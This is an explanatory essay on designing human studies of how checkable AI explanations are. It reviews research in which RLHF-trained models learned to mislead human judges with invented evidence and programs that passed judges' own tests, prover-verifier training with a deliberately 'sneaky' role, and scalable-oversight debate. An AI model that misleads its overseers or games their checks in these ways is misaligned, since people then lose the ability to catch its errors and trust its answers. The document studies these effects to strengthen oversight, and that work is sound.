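Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on people. They applied RLHF to two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None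 of the judges knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Overreliance before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgments before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Passages, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

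The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 points more often and got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the passage model was right about half the time, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers shrank by 31 points with the first reward and 15 with the second, twice the rise in mistaken judgments.

Before RLHF, the passage model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which helped judges spot wrong answers. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark.

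Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the passage questions was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither model could learn much about which answers were right, so the training could reward little except persuasive writing.

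Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, used a newer base model and made some other changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original failure, in which predicted ratings rose while accuracy fell, disappeared. With the newer model, it didn't return even when they cut the passages short again, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They tested only the version with chatbot users' preferences and didn't repeat the experiment with human judges.

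The judgments Wen and colleagues collected still show that people can become much worse at catching errors when a model has learned to sound right, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and other research has found signs of it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in conversations about products. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces a similar problem to objectives that reward a model for changing someone's beliefs without specifying how it should do so.

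### Training answers to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

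The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, so that it learned to reject the latest convincing but incorrect ones.

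Kirchner and colleagues wanted the helpful solutions to have two properties. Completeness means that the model's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a similar model could write to fool it. Neither property holds perfectly in practice, so they looked for approximate versions.

Their main test with people used 15,983 judgments from 75 paid judges. For each problem and each stage of training, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect solution where they could, and gave each person an equal mix. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

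The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. The paper's abstract says that people became less accurate at judging them as training progressed, but the data come from a pilot study in which 10 judges saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed because the judges may have learned or become tired, so it can't establish that the later sneaky solutions were harder to spot.

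The helpful model was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful model and 80% for the other. They tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check but keeps the same answer.

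In Kim and Lee's own experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs was right on 22.3%. This gap may overstate the translator's benefit, because the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its accuracy. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

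Kim and Lee's definition is more useful for a study with people because it separates checkability from accuracy. The verifier must accept correct solutions, but the model doesn't always have to be correct. How often people accept right answers then measures completeness, and overreliance measures how far soundness fails, at least for the wrong answers in the study.

Some researchers hope to improve soundness by letting the verifier question the model over several rounds. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q to the power of T. At 50% per round, one false claim in eight would survive three rounds. This requires a verifier who can recognise errors before becoming tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees of this kind also assume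 independent rounds. A reader who misunderstands an integral will probably misunderstand it in every round, so three rounds may catch few more errors than one round would.

### Step 1: collect right and wrong answers to the same questions

A study of checkability should start with questions that most of its judges can't easily answer. For each question, the researchers need a right answer and a wrong one from the same model, because if the wrong answers came only from the hardest questions, people might accept them because of the difficulty, whatever the format.

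Kirchner and colleagues paired their solutions in this way, but they dropped about a third of the problems because the 128 attempts at each were either all correct or all incorrect. This leaves out the questions that a model always gets wrong, where its errors may be the most convincing.

Each judge should see only one answer to each question, and the order should be random, unlike in the pilot with sneaky solutions.

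### Step 2: put every answer into every format

The answer must stay the same while its presentation changes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, including a bare answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller problems. To keep the answer constant, they had GPT-5 write all six versions for 140 problems and kept only the 27 problems on which all six reached the correct answer.

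To test whether people could find mistakes, they then inserted one error into each of 42 of these explanations and checked by hand that it was the only one. Fifty participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they detected and located errors better with the ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led people to report more errors in correct reasoning, which a study that counted only caught errors would have missed.

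This design has two weaknesses. Problems that GPT-5 solves in all six formats are probably easy. On the factual questions, the researchers could insert clean errors into only two of the formats, so those questions can't show which of the six is best.

Rewriting a fixed solution, as Kim and Lee's translator does, may be easier than generating each version separately, and it allows interactive formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged a model's reasoning more accurately with interactive formats than with plain text. Payment, time limits and answer length should be the same for every format.

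### Step 3: defend wrong answers as well as right ones

Explanations for wrong answers should be as fluent and confident as those for right answers, and should come from the same model with the same instructions. Otherwise people may learn to spot wrong answers by their clumsy writing, which would stop working as soon as the model wrote better.

Researchers can test for such clues before the main study. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. It could tell them apart almost perfectly from superficial features early in the training, but did little better than chance in the last round. In a study with people, a separate group could read the explanations without the questions and guess which ones defend wrong answers. If they guess well, people can detect wrong answers from the style of the explanations.

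The instructions should tell the model which answers are wrong in every format or in none. Otherwise one format has an advantage, as the maze path that turned blue at a wall did.

### Step 4: assign people to groups

Researchers should assign people at random, and at the same time, to the following groups.

| Group | What people see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The question | To measure how hard the question is and how long it takes to solve |
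| Answer only | The question and the AI's answer | To measure both acceptance rates without an explanation |
| One group for each format | The question, the same answer and an explanation | To measure how the format changes the two rates |

Comparing the unaided group's times with those of the other groups also shows whether checking an explanation is quicker than solving the problem.

Another way to measure what people believe without help is to ask each judge before showing the AI's output. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does this to separate the effect of a debate from what judges already knew. But asking for a first judgment can change how people treat the advice, as it did with the trainee teachers, so it is safer to have a separate group judge without the AI's help.

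Researchers also need to decide in advance which people to exclude. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the passage questions and kept 35 after a training phase. They removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. This is sensible for getting careful judgments, but it reduces the overreliance the study can find, because it excludes the people most likely to accept wrong answers.

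### Step 5: fix the rule for a winner

Before the study, researchers should write down what result would show that one format is more checkable than another. A reasonable rule is that the better format must lower overreliance and widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, each by more than chance would explain.

The first part excludes a format that makes people accept more right answers without catching more errors. Such a format may be worth using, but researchers should report it as a different kind of improvement. The second part excludes formats that only make people more sceptical.

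Zhu and colleagues propose a single score that averages a judge's accuracy with the explanation equally over four kinds of answer. The kinds depend on whether the answer was right and whether a judge who saw only the answer gave the correct verdict. Because the four kinds count equally, an accurate model can't earn a high score just because people always agree with it.

The score can still be misleading if the first verdicts depend heavily on chance. Suppose all the answers are equally hard, and any judge without an explanation gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. If one judge sorts the answers and a second judges them again without an explanation, the second will be right on about 80% of each kind, so the score will be about 0.8 although nobody has read an explanation. Researchers who use this score should also calculate it for an answer-only group.

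Judges can also rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, as they did on a five-point scale in Wen and colleagues' study. These ratings make it easier to tell whether a format improved people's judgment or only made them stricter.

### Step 6: work out how many judges to recruit

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers in one format and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40% in another. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgments of wrong answers in each group is

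n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 388.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.45 is the average of the two acceptance rates.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people accept more answers than others. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between any two of these judgments is r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.6 times as many, which is about 621 judgments, or about 155 people, in each group.

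Giving each person more wrong answers to judge reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. The study needs about 116 people per group if each person judges eight wrong answers, and at least 78 per group however many they judge. The researchers also have to guess the correlation until they have run a pilot.

Several things can raise the number:

- If the study compares three formats with the answer-only group and divides the 5% level among the three tests, it needs about 207 people per group.
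- To detect a 6-point rise from 50%, close to the average effect in the earlier experiments that reported both rates, it needs about 1,085 independent judgments, or 434 people per group.
- A test of the gap also depends on the judgments of right answers. If each person judges four right answers too, about 155 people are enough to detect a 10-point change in the gap when the people who accept more right answers also accept more wrong ones, with the same correlation of 0.2. If the two tendencies are unrelated, the number is closer to 290.

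The wrong answers must also vary, because otherwise one unusually convincing explanation could decide the result. With 40 different wrong answers divided among 155 people, each answer would get about 15 judgments in each group.

### Step 7: report both acceptance rates for every format

Team accuracy isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that each question has two possible answers, and judges see the same answers with either a fluent argument or a quotation from a source.

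| | Fluent argument | Quotation from a source |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 96% | 92% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Gap | 16 points | 42 points |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 58.0% | 71.0% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time | 92.2% | 89.9% |

The quotation is much more checkable than the fluent argument at every level of AI accuracy, but the fluent argument gives higher team accuracy once the AI is right more than about 88% of the time. As models improve, comparing formats by team accuracy will therefore increasingly favour the one that makes errors harder to notice.

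In 1,000 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would accept 80 wrong answers with the fluent argument and 50 with the quotation. They would reject 36 right answers with the argument and 72 with the quotation. The quotation is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation requires both error rates, not just team accuracy.

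False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also changes with the AI's accuracy, so it can't replace the two rates. When the AI can err in two directions, as when it screens proposals, the study should report overreliance separately for each.

### Half wrong answers or a realistic share

Researchers disagree about how many of the answers should be wrong. If half are wrong, each person needs to judge only eight answers to see four wrong ones. They would need to judge 40 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 80 if it is right 95% of the time.

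The objection is that people may behave differently when errors are common. They may check every answer if half contain mistakes, but may stop checking after reading 20 correct answers in a row. The formula for team accuracy can convert the results to any level of AI accuracy only if the two acceptance rates stay the same.

A study could test whether its result holds when errors are as rare as in ordinary use. In the main comparison, half the answers would be wrong. Two additional groups would see a realistic share of wrong answers, one with the answer alone and one with the most checkable format. Even if overreliance is higher when errors are rare, the format may keep its advantage. If the advantage shrinks or disappears, the result from the main comparison doesn't apply to ordinary use. These two groups would be expensive because their members would have to judge many more answers, and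 people may tire over 40 or 80 of them.

### Inserted errors or the model's own

Inserting an error lets researchers know exactly where the mistake is and put the same mistake into several formats. But the mistakes a model makes by itself may be harder or easier to notice than inserted ones. Wen and colleagues found a large difference between deliberate and unintended mistakes when they tested an automatic method of detecting bad programs from a model's internal activity. The method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in earlier work, where researchers had trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from the RLHF model.

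That test involved software, not people, but it is a good reason not to rely on inserted errors alone. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studies how the wording of a tool's output misleads AI agents and the automated verifiers that check them. It makes two separate measurements. In the first, the researchers wrote one false answer for each case and showed it to three verifiers, once with misleading wording and once with clear wording, so any change in the verdicts must come from the wording. In the second, they measured how often the verifiers accepted false answers that agents had written.

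The same division would work in studies with people. Fixed wrong answers can show whether a format causes people to accept more errors, and a separate sample of the model's own errors can show how often this is likely to happen. Kirchner and colleagues in effect used both kinds. The incorrect solutions in their main test were the helpful model's own mistakes, while those in their pilot came from a model instructed to add a subtle flaw. Only the main test was a sound experiment, so their results support the claim that the training made ordinary errors easier to judge, but not the claim that people could resist deliberate deception.

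### Lay judges and stronger models

A format that helps one kind of judge may not help another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two ways for a pair of models to advise a judge, which was also a language model. The pair either debated, arguing for different answers, or worked through their disagreement step by step. The second method did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. A study with only one level of judge would have missed this reversal.

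Researchers often use small language models as substitutes for people because they are much cheaper. The 2026 study of debate is a reason for caution. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) but, according to the paper's title, did not help weaker AI models in the same way. The evidence for the abstract's claim that the benefit carried over to related topics is much weaker. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0, so there is no reason to rule out chance.

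Zhu and colleagues checked how closely their substitutes matched the students in their study, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that judged from the answer alone, without reasoning first, scored 0.07, and it scored 0.50 when it also had the explanation. The agreement was moderate at best, and the group of students was small.

Results from today's models may also not hold for stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the most accurate tended to have the least checkable explanations, with the difference concentrated in their wrong answers. Better models may defend their mistakes more convincingly, or they may fail mainly on harder questions, where any mistake is difficult to see. Comparing the models on questions that all of them got wrong would help to separate these two possibilities.

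Paid judges given 45 seconds could often check grade-school mathematics because they could do it themselves. Alignment researchers are concerned with tasks for which people lack the necessary skill. *To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests that people may judge complex answers more accurately with a whole document than with short passages from it.

Researchers could vary the difference in ability between the judge and the AI by asking lay people, students and specialists to judge the same answers from weaker and stronger models. Where no answer key exists, specialists with as much time as they need would also supply the correct verdicts. If the same format works best at every level tested, that would be some evidence that it will keep working as the difference grows. If the ranking of formats reverses, as it did when the judges were language models, a result from lay judges and school mathematics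 can't be used to choose a format for answers that no person could have produced.
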